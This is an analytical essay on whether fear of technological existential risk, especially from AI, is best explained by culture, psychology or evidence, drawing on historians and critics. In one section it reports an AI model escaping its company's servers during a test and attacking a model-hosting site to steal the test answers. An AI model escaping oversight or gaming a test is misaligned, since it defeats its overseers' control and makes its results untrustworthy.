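# Is pessimism about technological existential risk a cultural or psychological phenomenon?

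## What is being asked: pessimism, risk and explanation

Many people expect technology to bring disaster on the whole human species, through nuclear war, engineered disease or artificial intelligence (AI). Some writers treat this expectation mainly as a reflection of people's culture, their temperament or the mood of the period they live in. Others treat it as a judgment about the world that should be tested against the evidence and that calls for action if it is correct.

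Two recent works on AI take these opposing positions. In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026), the essayist Ben Landau-Taylor argues that Western societies have had an appetite for stories of technological doom since the First World War, and that AI is the latest subject for them. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares, a co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) with anything like today's methods, everyone on Earth will die. They want the world to stop before that happens.

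The two works contradict each other less than they seem to. Landau-Taylor concedes that each prediction of doom has its own reasoning, which readers should judge separately from the pattern. Yudkowsky and Soares could grant that the public has a taste for doom without giving up any of their argument, because a society that craves stories about lethal machines might also be building one.

### Existential risk

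The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the subject in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) lists three cases besides extinction, the most obvious one: humanity survives but never reaches the highest levels of technology, reaches them in a permanently dismal form, or reaches them in good condition but later ruins its prospects permanently.

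The bar for existential risk is deliberately high. Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Unlike most people, Parfit saw a larger gap between the two wars than between peace and the 99% war, because the surviving 1% could rebuild and all of future history depends on them.

Critics find this threshold callous. *Calamity Theory*, a book on the philosophy of existential risk, objects in its opening chapter, *Endgame Philosophy*, that the definition excludes genocide, slavery and every catastrophe on record. It adds that people who commit genocide try to remake humanity permanently, which ought to qualify even on Bostrom's own wording. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds the notion not fully clear and asks, among other things, whether it should be defined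 by lost potential or by lost expected value. The threshold matters here because even a terrible catastrophe can fall below it. Someone who expects a war that kills a hundred million people, followed by a slow recovery, may still estimate existential risk at close to zero.

A figure such as "20% this century" expresses a degree of confidence. Bostrom uses probability to mean the confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have on the evidence now available. By this definition, a cave is unsafe if you can't tell whether a hungry lion lives in it, even if it turns out to be empty. In 2013 Bostrom reported that people who had examined the question typically put total existential risk this century at 10–20%, and warned that these figures rested heavily on subjective judgment. P(doom), the common shorthand for a person's estimate of the chance that AI brings about an existential catastrophe,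 also rests heavily on subjective judgment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for calculating it. Each figure reflects one person's view of how fast AI will develop, how hard it is to control and how well governments will cope.

Cultural and psychological explanations are more plausible when there is little data to constrain a risk estimate. Astronomers can estimate asteroid risk from craters, and few people attribute their estimates to mood. AI has no comparable record, so mood can have more influence on estimates of its risk.

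Thin evidence doesn't automatically justify a low estimate, however. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of some disaster at one in a million, but there is one chance in a thousand that the analysis contains a serious mistake, in which case the true chance of disaster is one in a hundred. The possible mistake alone contributes a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. Bostrom concludes more generally that for very improbable disasters, most of the risk may come from the chance that the reassuring calculation is wrong.

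### Four attitudes with one name

"Pessimism" can refer to at least four attitudes in these debates. The first is a high risk estimate, the belief that the probability of existential catastrophe is large, which the philosopher David Thorstad calls "existential risk pessimism". The second is a gloomy mood or disposition. The third is a low opinion of progress, the expectation that science and technology, on the whole, make the world worse. The fourth is fatalism, the belief that catastrophe cannot be averted and that trying to avert it is therefore pointless.

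Any one of them can occur without the others. An engineer might sleep well, love new gadgets and think vaccines are the best thing humans ever made, yet put the chance of existential catastrophe this century at 20% and change jobs to work on reducing it. A retired teacher might be gloomy by temperament and expect worse schools, worse manners and a slow national decline, but laugh at talk of extinction because people have always muddled through. A contented furniture maker might believe that industry and screens have left people worse off than their grandparents, and campaign with some success to keep phones out of the village school, but never worry about the end of the world. A mildly fatalistic insurance agent might think that nobody could do anything about a large enough comet, but put the odds of one coming at one in a million and otherwise be fond of technology and of life.

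People combine these attitudes in ways that the word "pessimism" doesn't capture. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have mentioned chances of doom of roughly 10–25% while their companies kept developing AI. Commercial pressure may partly explain this, so their conduct is weak evidence of how they feel about progress. But it does show that people can give a high estimate of a technology's risk without opposing it.

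Bostrom is a clearer case because he gives reasons. In his *Existential Risks FAQ* (2013), he argues against stopping technological progress to avoid the danger, because some technologies protect against others, a general halt would probably fail, and the attempt could cause conflict that raised the risk. He also holds that never developing advanced technology would be an existential catastrophe, so a favourable view of progress is part of how he understands the danger. When asked whether the topic is gloomy, he replies that famine and war are gloomy too, but that all such topics are also uplifting because progress on them can increase human happiness.

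Fatalism is the attitude that outsiders most often read into a high estimate. Big Think's *Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come* calls Yudkowsky a fatalist, along with Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who predicted mass famine in 1968. The label is understandable. According to the magazine Arc, Yudkowsky puts the odds of doom at 99.5% and Soares puts them above 95%, which in practice looks little different from calling doom inevitable. But Yudkowsky and Soares write that the situation "is not hopeless", since nobody has built a superintelligence yet and people can still prevent it, and they ask for a worldwide ban on research toward one. A fatalist would see no point in a ban, whereas they give such high odds mostly because they think humanity is unlikely to agree to one.

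### Causes and reasons

A cultural explanation of any of these attitudes appeals to something people share, such as stories, institutions or a historical moment. Another essay in Palladium traces the fear of AI back past computers and factories to Icarus, whose wax wings failed him, and to the Golem of Prague, a protector that became a danger. On this account, people interpret new machines through old stories. A psychological explanation appeals to features of the individual mind, such as biases, temperament or a need for safety or importance. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Philip Tetlock's forecasting research for the claim that experts consistently overestimate the risks from their own field.

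Cultural and psychological explanations can combine, since a story everybody knows may affect anxious people most. But if pessimism is mainly cultural, it should vary between decades and countries, whereas if it mainly depends on temperament, it should differ between siblings who grew up on the same films. Psychology can also explain why some people are not worried. Bostrom suggests that people find existential risk silly partly because no existential catastrophe has ever happened.

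People who believe in the risk explain their belief with arguments about the technology. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) sets out Yudkowsky and Soares's case, which starts from how developers produce an AI system. Developers repeatedly adjust billions of numbers until the outputs come out right, rather than designing the system's behaviour part by part, so they barely understand how the finished system works. This training shapes the system's goals only indirectly. Similarly, evolution gave humans a taste for sugar because sugar carried energy, and humans went on to invent sucralose, which is sweet but carries none. A system with strange goals and superior abilities would then take the resources it needed, much as people clear orangutans' forests without hating orangutans.

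Every step in that argument can be challenged. A critic might show that training can instil stable and decent goals, or that humans would notice the trouble in time. A discovery about Yudkowsky's childhood or about Hollywood would not weaken any of the steps.

This is the difference between the cause of a belief and its justification. For example, a woman might refuse to drive over a bridge because she has seen a crack in its main girder. She has looked closely at bridges ever since her uncle died when another one collapsed. His death explains why she was looking, but the crack is her reason for thinking the bridge unsafe. An engineer deciding whether to close the road would inspect the girder.

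Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) make this distinction in *Why They Disagree*, a study of what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast say about AI. They write that accounts based on worldviews and moral values try to explain why people come to hold different beliefs, whereas they break each argument into its premises to find where opposing arguments diverge. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, reasons that permanent control of a superintelligence would require extremely complex software with no bugs for a century or more, that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely, and that extinction allows no second attempt. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why Yampolskiy argues this way or whether his premises are true, which are separate questions from how his argument is structured.

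Some causes may count against a belief, but all beliefs, including true ones, have causes. A debunking explanation (an account of why people hold a belief, offered as a reason to doubt it) therefore has to show more than that the belief has a cause.

### A recent idea

Stories about the end of the world are ancient, but the idea that humanity could die out, with no god or cosmic cycle to restore it, is much more recent. Both sides of the dispute draw on the history of that idea.

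Émile Torres, a historian of the idea of human extinction, recounts much of its history in Salon's *We're all gonna die!*. In the sixth century BC, the Greek philosopher Xenophanes inferred from fossil sea creatures found on land that floods periodically wiped out all human life, but he thought humanity always came back. Christianity later made even temporary extinction close to unthinkable in the West, because God's plan required human beings to be there at the end.

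Thomas Moynihan, another historian, places the break in the Enlightenment. In *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (2020), he writes that people have understood permanent extinction only in the last couple of centuries, and his book *X-Risk* attributes this understanding to the new sciences, not to religious prophecy. Earlier thinkers had assumed that nature never loses anything valuable for good, so if the Earth perished, beings like us would live on elsewhere or arise again. Geological evidence of vanished species overturned that assumption, and by the 1770s some natural philosophers were calculating the odds of a comet strike.

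Torres dates the idea of permanent extinction later, to the nineteenth century, when religion lost influence among educated people and physicists formulated the second law of thermodynamics. In the 1850s scientists realised that the Sun must eventually burn out and the Earth freeze. The two historians' dates differ partly because Moynihan looks for the first people to think of permanent extinction, while Torres looks for a threat that scientists found credible and a public ready to believe them.

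According to Torres, most people in the decade after the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 thought atomic bombs might wreck civilization but would not wipe out humanity. That changed in the mid-1950s with the hydrogen bomb. Castle Bravo, an American test in the Marshall Islands, exploded with two and a half times the expected force, and instruments detected its radioactive particles in North America, Europe, India and Australia. Within the year, the philosopher Bertrand Russell warned some eight million radio listeners of "universal death".

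Torres calls such shared outlooks "existential moods", a phrase that also heads the first part of the book *Human Extinction* (2024). The word might suggest that the fear floated free of the facts. In this episode the mood followed a measurement. Fallout on several continents caused people to be afraid, and it was also a respectable reason to be. Where a cause and a reason coincide like this, a cultural history of the fear casts no doubt on it. (Whether enough fallout to kill everyone was ever likely is a further question, and a technical one.)

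Tyler Austin Harper, a scholar of environmental studies, is more suspicious of this history. In *Elites Against Extinction*, a review of Moynihan's book, Harper (2021) complains that the word "eugenics" never appears in its 424 pages, although British eugenicists were among the keenest students of extinction between the wars. In 1936 the biologist Julian Huxley said that without eugenics humanity would gradually destroy itself. The precedent is awkward because an eminent scientist's confident warning owed a good deal to the prejudices of a movement. Yet Harper doesn't conclude that today's dangers are imaginary, and refers to "grave threats" and calls the wish to prevent extinction laudable. Moynihan objects to the suspicious method itself. In an interview with the podcast Hear This Idea, he opposes histories written to delegitimise present standards and offers the discovery of extinction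 as a case where thought plainly advanced.

### Three questions

The dispute is about what causes any of the four forms of pessimism, whether that cause is relevant to the truth of a high risk estimate, and what the answers imply for action.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the next. Suppose researchers showed that culture inflates people's estimates tenfold, so that the engineer's 20% should be 2%. She would learn something important about herself, but she might still keep her new job, since few people would board an aircraft with a 2% chance of crashing. The fatalist accepts the full 20% and still sees no reason to act.

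## Fear of catastrophe as the mood of a tired society

One answer to the question of causes is that people fear technological catastrophe because their society is worn out. This is a fatigue account, an explanation of attitudes to catastrophe by social tiredness, and in this form the tiredness causes the fear. (Other writers appeal to tiredness to explain why fear fades.)

According to this explanation, something such as a lost war, a long economic slowdown or an upheaval in daily life first damages a society's faith in its future. People then become anxious without being sure what about, and finally attach this anxiety to whichever technology is prominent at the time. This would explain why the fear persists while its object keeps changing. In Palladium, Landau-Taylor lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation, global warming and AI as its successive objects.

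Few writers defend all three steps, and they disagree about what tired the society in the first place.

### Decline and decadence

The German writer Oswald Spengler presented the grandest version of this idea in *The Decline of the West*, which began to appear in 1918. He argued that civilizations have seasons and that the West had entered its winter in the nineteenth century. Sandall's *The Decline of the West, and unacknowledged debts* lists the symptoms as ever more ingenious machines, moral nihilism and a "millenarian religiosity" about to flourish. Spengler called Western culture "Faustian", after the scholar who sold his soul for knowledge and power. He wrote that Faustian man "has become the slave of his creation", in a passage that the Austrian mystic Rudolf Steiner quoted in a 1922 lecture, now in the Rudolf Steiner Archive.

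In Spengler's scheme, a culture dies and people with "other souls" build another, which falls well short of extinction or any other existential catastrophe. The philosopher Gregory Swer finds in the *Decline* a suggestion that the West might postpone its end by reconciling technical reason with what was left of its cultural life. Spengler was closer to fatalism by 1931, when he ended *Man and Technics* with a Roman soldier who dies at his post in Pompeii because nobody has relieved him.

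In *The Idea of Decline in Western History* (1997), the historian Arthur Herman traces the belief that civilization must end across two centuries of thought, starting with nineteenth-century theories of racial degeneration. According to UnHerd, his main point is that theories of decline develop along with theories of progress. This is hard to reconcile with the fatigue account, because it implies that pessimism regularly accompanies confidence. Writers can inherit gloom from other writers without anyone being tired. In *Slippery Slope*, a review of the book published in the Los Angeles Times during a long American boom, the reviewer found that all four of one morning's opinion columns brooded on decline or disaster, and called the habit "a cultural convention".

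Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, gives the most developed recent version of this argument. In the Washington Examiner's *Q&A with Ross Douthat*, he defines decadence as "stagnation, drift, and repetition" at a high level of wealth and power. He borrows the term from the historian Jacques Barzun, who wrote that in such periods "boredom and fatigue are the great historical forces" (quoted in the Claremont Review of Books). Douthat's evidence includes slow growth, low birth rates, gridlocked institutions and endless film sequels. He dates the start to between 1965 and 1975, with the 1969 moon landing as a convenient marker.

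Douthat's *The Decadent Society* (2020) describes a condition in which people fear catastrophe but also "pine for it", because the alternative is to accept that they are stuck for good. Much of the alarm in such a society is performance. The Week's *Comfortably numb America* quotes his comparison between the early 1970s, when more than 2,500 bombs went off in the United States in 18 months, and the internet age, when radicals mostly rage at a screen and then go shopping. If talk of AI doom were this kind of performance, the people who talked about it would seldom act on it, but some have changed careers or campaigned for a ban.

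A critic who reviewed the book for Econlib complained of "a theory of everything", and the complaint is partly fair. Stagnation, falling fertility and bad television may have separate causes. If they do, there is no single tiredness that could explain the fear of catastrophe.

### Thiel on stagnation and the bomb

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, shares much of Douthat's diagnosis. In *The End of the Future*, he calls science and technology the "twin plinths" of modern Western civilization, so a slowdown in them threatens everything built on them. In a June 2025 interview with Douthat, as The Nation (2025) reported, Thiel said the West had entered a stagnation in the 1970s that would continue without a radical shake-up.

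Thiel had told the story of the lost faith ten years earlier, in First Things' *Against Edenism*. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, was "a great achievement that led to tremendous disillusionment". The disillusionment took full hold in the 1970s, when the Apollo programme collapsed and the baby boomers turned to culture wars. As evidence of the new mood, Thiel offers science-fiction films from *The Terminator* to *Avatar*, nearly all of which show technology as a trap, and says that nobody makes a film with an environmental extremist as the arch-villain. (Somebody just had: the villain of *Kingsman* wants to kill most of humanity to save the climate.)

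More recently, Thiel has added a political warning to the diagnosis. D'Ancona's *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist* reports that in the 2025 interview Thiel said the Antichrist would rise by stoking fear of AI, nuclear weapons and environmental disaster. Lichtenberg's *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet at his 'Antichrist' theory* (2026) describes a July 2026 essay in which Thiel and Sam Wolfe portray the Antichrist as a benevolent administrator who uses existential risk to justify sweeping authority. In the essay, AI safety researchers such as Yudkowsky are this figure's unwitting "legionnaires". Lichtenberg points out that the portrait fits everyone who might regulate Thiel's investments. Thiel's financial interest is a reason to check the argument closely, but it does not make the argument false.

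### Anxiety in search of an object

Thiel and Douthat concentrate on the first step, the loss of faith, while the sociologist Frank Furedi is better known for the second. In *Culture of Fear* (1997), Furedi argued that Western societies had become more fearful, even as their members lived longer and safer lives, because they had lost confidence in people's ability to cope with uncertainty. Such a society treats food additives, strangers and new machines in much the same way, and how frightened people are has little to do with the actual danger.

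A critic who accepts this can treat any popular warning as a symptom. An essay in First Things (2026) opens by saying that the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book reveals everything one needs to know about "our collective state of mind". It then grants that the book's argument is serious and nuanced, which also seems relevant.

Stephanie Wakefield, a geographer at Florida Atlantic University, gives the most intricate account of the third step in *Frontier Panic* (Wakefield, 2026). It begins with the shock of going online. Within two decades, smartphones, social media and sensors connected people to a "global online nervous system", an experience with no precedent. Wakefield argues that the artists and academics of the 2010s expressed this shock as fear for the climate. Their installations of melting ice and underwater DJ booths were really a response to their own move into a new technological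 habitat. On this view, climate fear was displaced anxiety, and AI turns that anxiety back towards its "actual referent", the technology that caused it.

Wakefield also traces similar vocabulary from environmental fears to fears about AI. In 2010 the Earth system scientist Johan Rockström compared humanity to a man at the edge of Victoria Falls and recommended a fence upstream. His planetary boundaries marked out a "safe operating space for humanity". AI companies now write of capability thresholds, and since about 2023 the term "frontier model" has meant a dangerous system as well as an advanced one. The resemblance is real but is weak evidence of a shared anxiety, because thresholds are useful wherever harm rises steeply past some point. Doctors set them for blood pressure, and engineers set them for dams.

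None of these writers set out their claims as forecasts, but each account implies something about who should be afraid, when, and of what.

| Account | Who | When | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spengler | The West, but not younger cultures | From the nineteenth century onwards | The machine in general |
| Herman | People steeped in the literature of decline | In booms as well as slumps | Whatever modern life seems to be ruining |
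| Douthat | Rich, ageing, stagnant societies | From about 1970 until the stagnation ends | Any disaster big enough to break the routine |
| Thiel | People who grasp what the new weapons can do | After 1945, with a delay | Technologies with a violent use |
| Furedi | Safe societies that distrust human abilities | As confidence falls, whatever the danger | Large and small hazards alike |
| Wakefield | People immersed in digital networks | As the networks spread | The climate first, then AI |

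Researchers can test the first column by comparing countries, since people in stagnant societies should be more frightened than people in growing ones. The other two can be checked against the historical record.

### Stagnation or fast change?

People also feared technology during the decades of rapid growth after the Second World War, which is evidence against the idea that stagnation breeds fear. The alarm over the hydrogen bomb in the mid-1950s came well before the slowdown that Douthat and Thiel describe. The writer Virginia Postrel makes a similar case about milder fears in an essay excerpted in Isegoria's *Peter Thiel Is Wrong About the Future* (2014). In February 1961, Time magazine warned that automation was eliminating jobs and might keep the economy from creating enough new ones. At least nine episodes of the original *Star Trek* featured threatening or out-of-control computers.

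The Frailest Thing's *Why We're Anxious About Technological Stagnation, And Why We Shouldn't Be* defends part of the fatigue account against Postrel. It concedes that Americans had mixed feelings about many inventions, but argues that they greeted the grandest ones with something like awe and that losing this experience could well leave people anxious. This is plausible, but the atomic bomb, the grand technology most capable of killing everyone, is the one exception the blog makes to this pattern of awe.

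Fear of catastrophe can also come before the shock that supposedly produced it. H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free*, a novel about atomic bombs, in 1914, on the eve of the First World War and three decades before the Manhattan Project. One novelist does not represent the public mood, but Wells got the idea from reading about radium, before the war had devastated Europe.

Fear of AI rose, subsided and rose again within four years, too quickly for civilizational tiredness or a stagnation that began around 1970 to explain. According to YouGov polling reported by New Humanist, the share of Britons who named AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction rose from 7% in 2022 to 17% in 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two polls. In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reported that most people had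 moved on and were using AI to plan children's birthday parties. Four months later Wakefield wrote that "panic is in the air".

A defender could reply that stagnation makes people prone to fear and events trigger it. The YouGov figures are compatible with that, since a question about the top three causes of extinction measures which dangers people pick, not how frightened they are. The same amount of fear might have moved to a new object, as the third step predicts. But then the fatigue account no longer explains when people become afraid of AI. At most it explains why people are so fearful in general, which a poll that ranks dangers can't show.

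The third step is that anxiety attaches itself to whatever technology is prominent. If that were true, smartphones would have inspired the great extinction fear of the 2010s, since almost everybody carried one. People blamed smartphones for loneliness and lost sleep, but hardly anyone thought they would end the human species. The apocalyptic fears were about the climate instead, and later about AI. Thiel's account fits this pattern better than Douthat's, because it ties fear to what a technology could do. Wakefield's can also fit, but only if people who feared climate change were really afraid of smartphones.

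### Warnings from the people building it

The best-known warnings about AI have come from people who were building it, whereas a tired society's warnings should come from people who feel left behind or shut out of the future. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, asked the public in 2023 to imagine something as far above human intelligence as humans are above a frog. Wakefield notes that employees of every major AI laboratory, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Mark Chen, signed a July 2026 open letter calling for time to address risks and strengthen oversight. Compact's *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here* remarks that Andrew Carnegie, the nineteenth-century steel magnate, "never promised to bring on the apocalypse".

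It is hard to believe that these engineers are bored or that their field has stalled. A supporter of the fatigue account might answer that engineers watch the same films as everyone else. They also spend more time online than most people, so Wakefield's version of the account fits them better than Douthat's.

Self-interest is a more common explanation. The Observer, in its headline to an essay by the writer Kenan Malik, accused technology giants of "inciting existential fears to evade scrutiny". The 2026 letter's request for more oversight seems to count against that accusation, although Wakefield suspects that the laboratories want a kind of oversight that only their own experts could supply. Self-interest may motivate some of the signatories. That explanation would replace the fatigue account, because a company that exaggerates a danger for advantage is acting from calculation rather than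 fatigue.

The remaining possibility is that the people building AI know something others don't. Spiked's *The problem with AI apocalypticism* (2023) disputes this, arguing that Hinton may be a genius at developing AI but that his claims about human intelligence are "absolute nonsense". Skill in one field indeed confers no authority in another, but this objection disputes Hinton's claims about minds and machines and doesn't explain his mood.

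### Can anyone refute a displacement theory?

Wakefield's essay opens with an event from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of the company's servers during a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to steal the test answers. The break-in itself is an obvious explanation for the alarm that followed. Wakefield accepts that some dangers are real, such as a Pentagon hack or a giant privacy breach, but sees the further claim of an existential threat as the product of a moral and political movement. The essay gives no data on anyone's anxiety and does not examine the arguments for that further claim.

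The problem with the displacement theory is that almost any fear can count as evidence for it. On this theory, people who feared climate change were anxious about networks without knowing it, and people who fear AI have found the right target. Wakefield also starts the "cybernetic revolution" in the middle of the twentieth century, so every fear since the hydrogen bomb could count. If the shock came from smartphones and social media instead, the theory has trouble explaining earlier pessimism, because Herman was already discussing Al Gore's eco-pessimism in 1997, ten years before the first iPhone.

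Displacement also makes most sense when people can't voice a fear directly, but people constantly voiced their fear of digital networks. The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023) mocks a set of commentators who had made careers out of warning about ranking algorithms and manipulative design before they turned to extinction. Their move from networks to AI gives Wakefield some support, but they had already voiced their worries about networks openly, without expressing them as a fear of melting ice.

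The theory would be more useful if it made predictions that could turn out to be false. It might predict that heavy users of social media fear climate change more than light users who know just as much climate science, or that a person's fear about the climate drops as their fear of AI rises. Researchers could also check whether climate fear rose in each country as smartphones spread there. If it instead rose first where floods and heatwaves were worst, regardless of when smartphones arrived, Wakefield would be wrong about climate fear.

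Without such tests, we cannot decide between rival accounts of what people are really afraid of, because the same frightened newspaper column could be cited in support of each. Wakefield finds digital networks beneath the fear of AI. Malik (2024), in *Fear of Democracy as Fear of Technology*, finds a fear of democracy beneath the fear of technology. In remarks quoted by Arc, Thiel says that existential risk "distracts us" from stagnation.

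### Danger first, tiredness second

Fear may also be a cause of the fatigue rather than a result of it. Thiel, who supplies much of the material for the fatigue account, suggested this in an interview with the Hoover Institution. Asked why progress had slowed, he said that if he had to choose a single narrative, it would be that science and technology are dangerous and people noticed. In his account, nuclear weapons took a quarter of a century to have this effect. Around 1970, people realized that they could blow up the world twenty times over and that the rockets going to the Moon were helping to build better missiles, and they began to ask what the point was.

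Thiel extends the idea to biotechnology. He would like a ticker-tape parade for the inventors of the mRNA vaccine but thinks it would immediately remind people of risky virus research in Wuhan. He still considers the slowdown a catastrophe, but "not simply a failure", because the alternatives frightened people for good reason. He also suspects that dystopian fiction may reveal something about where technology leads, which is a more generous reading of the genre than the one in *Against Edenism*.

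On this account, a real danger causes fear, and the fear causes the loss of energy. Living under a threat can wear people out, as it did during the pandemic. Fear and fatigue could also reinforce each other. In remarks that Arc quotes, Thiel calls stagnation and existential risk "complementary", since the risk pushes society towards stagnation. So a finding that tired societies are fearful would not by itself support the fatigue account, because the fear might have caused the tiredness.

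The dates favour Thiel's order over Douthat's, since fear of the hydrogen bomb came a decade or more before the slowdown, but they don't show that the fear caused it. Thiel himself calls the slowdown "overdetermined" and mentions overregulation, failing educational institutions and the growing difficulty of making discoveries. A delay of 25 years leaves time for all of these to have contributed. Computing is also an exception, because television audiences had been watching murderous computers since the 1960s, yet it is the field in which Thiel says progress continued. Fear may slow a technology only when the danger is already present, as it was with nuclear reactors, which made plutonium, but not with the computers of the 1960s, which mostly processed payrolls.

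## Repeated predictions of technological doom and how they fade

People tend to stop talking about predictions that technology will soon destroy civilization, usually without anyone announcing that the danger has passed. In an April 2026 essay in Palladium, Landau-Taylor suggests that the fear ends because the public gets tired of waiting for an apocalypse that never comes.

### The life of a prediction

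Landau-Taylor first asks when the pattern began. Medieval Christians who expected the end of the world believed that Christ would bring it about and that a permanent utopia would follow. The early Industrial Revolution produced no popular fear of technological apocalypse. When Benjamin Franklin watched the first hot air balloons, he hoped that air power would convince kings of the folly of war. In the later nineteenth century, some intellectuals worried that industrial civilization would end when coal ran out, but the public took almost no notice.

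He argues that the fear suddenly became widespread after the First World War. In a 1932 history of mining, T. A. Rickard paused to ask whether humanity would follow the Gadarene swine "down the steep slope of perdition". People then mostly feared some unknown weapon at some unknown date. After the Second World War, they began to fear particular technologies and to expect disaster within their own lifetimes.

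Each popular prediction since then has developed similarly. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilization if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound. For example, enough radioactive cobalt, spread evenly over the Earth, would kill everyone outside a shelter. Some of these intellectuals then describe how the disaster could happen within a decade or two, using looser arguments but stating their assumptions. Activists, journalists and film-makers repeat the story without the assumptions. The public waits twenty or thirty years for the disaster, and then most people lose interest, though a few still believe the prediction and much of the science fiction about it now seems dated.

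Landau-Taylor thinks the mistake is leaping from "possible in principle" to "soon". The 2025 scenario *AI 2027* had to add a note explaining that 2027 was only its single most likely year for human-level AI and that its median estimates ran from 2028 to 2032, but this caveat was harder to remember than the date in the title.

He accepts that none of this shows whether a given prediction is true, which depends on its technical merits. He also accepts the interwar observation that technology's power to destroy keeps growing. On that reasoning, humanity is closer to a technological catastrophe than it was in 1918, though the catastrophe might be five or five hundred years away.

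### Two letters from the 1860s

Predictions of technological doom are older than the First World War. In April 1862, a month after the first battle between ironclad warships, the future historian Henry Adams wrote to his brother that science might one day let "the human race commit suicide by blowing up the world". In June 1863 the writer Samuel Butler, then farming sheep in New Zealand, sent a Christchurch newspaper a letter called *Darwin among the Machines*. Butler argued that machines were evolving much faster than animals and would eventually keep humans as humans keep horses and dogs. He called for every machine to be destroyed. He was at least half joking, and later reused the idea in his satirical novel *Erewhon*.

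Neither letter refutes Landau-Taylor's claim, which is about how popular such fears were, because one letter was private and the other appeared in a small colonial newspaper. But his evidence of public feeling after 1918 comes largely from a mining writer, a novelist and three British politicians, and there were no opinion polls. His best evidence is that governments set up the League of Nations and agreed to limit their warships in the Washington Naval Treaty, while nobody had taken such steps in response to Adams or Butler.

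### The panic of the 1920s

Harper (2024), in *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule*, draws a different lesson from the same period. In Harper's account, rapid changes in science, technology or geopolitics set off an "extinction panic", a short, intense period of pessimism about humanity's survival that subsides as people get used to the changes. People in the 1920s had just been through a pandemic, a world war and a run of startling inventions.

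Some prominent people feared that humanity might destroy itself. In September 1924 Winston Churchill published an essay called "Shall We All Commit Suicide?", in which he wondered whether a bomb the size of an orange might one day "blast a township at a stroke". H. G. Wells expected a series of new wars to end in extinction or in a degradation that people could not yet understand. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane wrote in 1925 that if people learned to use the energy inside the atom, he knew of nothing short of divine intervention that would save them from annihilation.

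Machines frightened people too. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), artificial workers called robots wipe out humanity. After the play opened in Tokyo in 1923, the biology professor Makoto Nishimura took its plot so seriously that he set out to build a benevolent robot as a safeguard.

Harper suggests that such episodes are elite panics, which powerful people create and spread because they fear losing their privileges. This explanation fits Churchill, who was moving to the right at the time, better than Haldane, a socialist. It is also hard to test, because prominent people wrote most of what survives from any decade. Harper argues more convincingly that the writers shared a belief that human beings are too violent and selfish to save themselves.

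Harper objects most to fatalism, the belief that catastrophe is certain. He recalls a dinner at which a student, convinced that planetary collapse was inevitable, asked whether she and her friends would need to buy guns. Such certainty is oddly comforting, he argues, because nobody has a duty to prevent a catastrophe that is bound to happen. His argument doesn't apply to someone who puts the risk at 20% and works to reduce it, and Harper himself asks governments to spend heavily on AI and other existential risks.

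He cites the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, as evidence that action is possible. Less than a year earlier, Churchill had warned that only the first chapter of the "terrible book" of chemical warfare had been written, yet armies did not use such weapons on Europe's battlefields in the Second World War. The treaty probably deserves only part of the credit. Italy had ratified it and still used mustard gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, against people who couldn't retaliate in kind.

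### What became of the dangers

A prediction of doom can fail because there was never much danger, because people averted the danger, or because the disaster hasn't happened yet. Landau-Taylor's cases include all three, sometimes grouped under a single name.

In 1932 the former prime minister Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilization, and that air power would do more of the damage than anything else. Bombers did burn whole cities in the Second World War, but civilization survived. Landau-Taylor estimates that the war killed about 7% of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War of the seventeenth century, and that new weapons such as tanks and aircraft probably caused less than a tenth of the deaths. Baldwin was wrong about the end of civilization, but his warning about bombers was fairly good, and Churchill's prediction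 of an orange-sized bomb was a reasonable guess at the atomic bomb of 1945.

Fears of nuclear fallout were also partly a false alarm and partly justified. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard popularized the idea of a "cobalt bomb" that would poison the ground for years, and many people came to fear that one war could sterilize the planet. Nobody built such a bomb, and the weather spreads fallout too unevenly to cover the whole Earth. Fallout from ordinary tests was a smaller but real danger, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain largely removed by signing a treaty in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere.

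Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted mass starvation in the 1970s and said it was too late to prevent it. The world's population has since more than doubled, and food is more plentiful, in large part because of new varieties of wheat and rice. People were already working on the problem before the book came out. India had started importing high-yielding wheat seed on a large scale in 1966.

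*The Limits to Growth* (1972) added two more fears, that industry would exhaust its raw materials and that it would poison the world. Metals and fuels are more abundant now than they were then, so the first fear was a false alarm, at least for the following half century. Pollution is a different matter. Landau-Taylor says that industry proved "perfectly able to solve" it with air scrubbers, lined landfills and similar inventions, but he also notes that most wealthy countries made these improvements compulsory. Factories had little reason to install scrubbers until the law required them. (His claim that smog no longer chokes the cities would surprise people in Delhi.)

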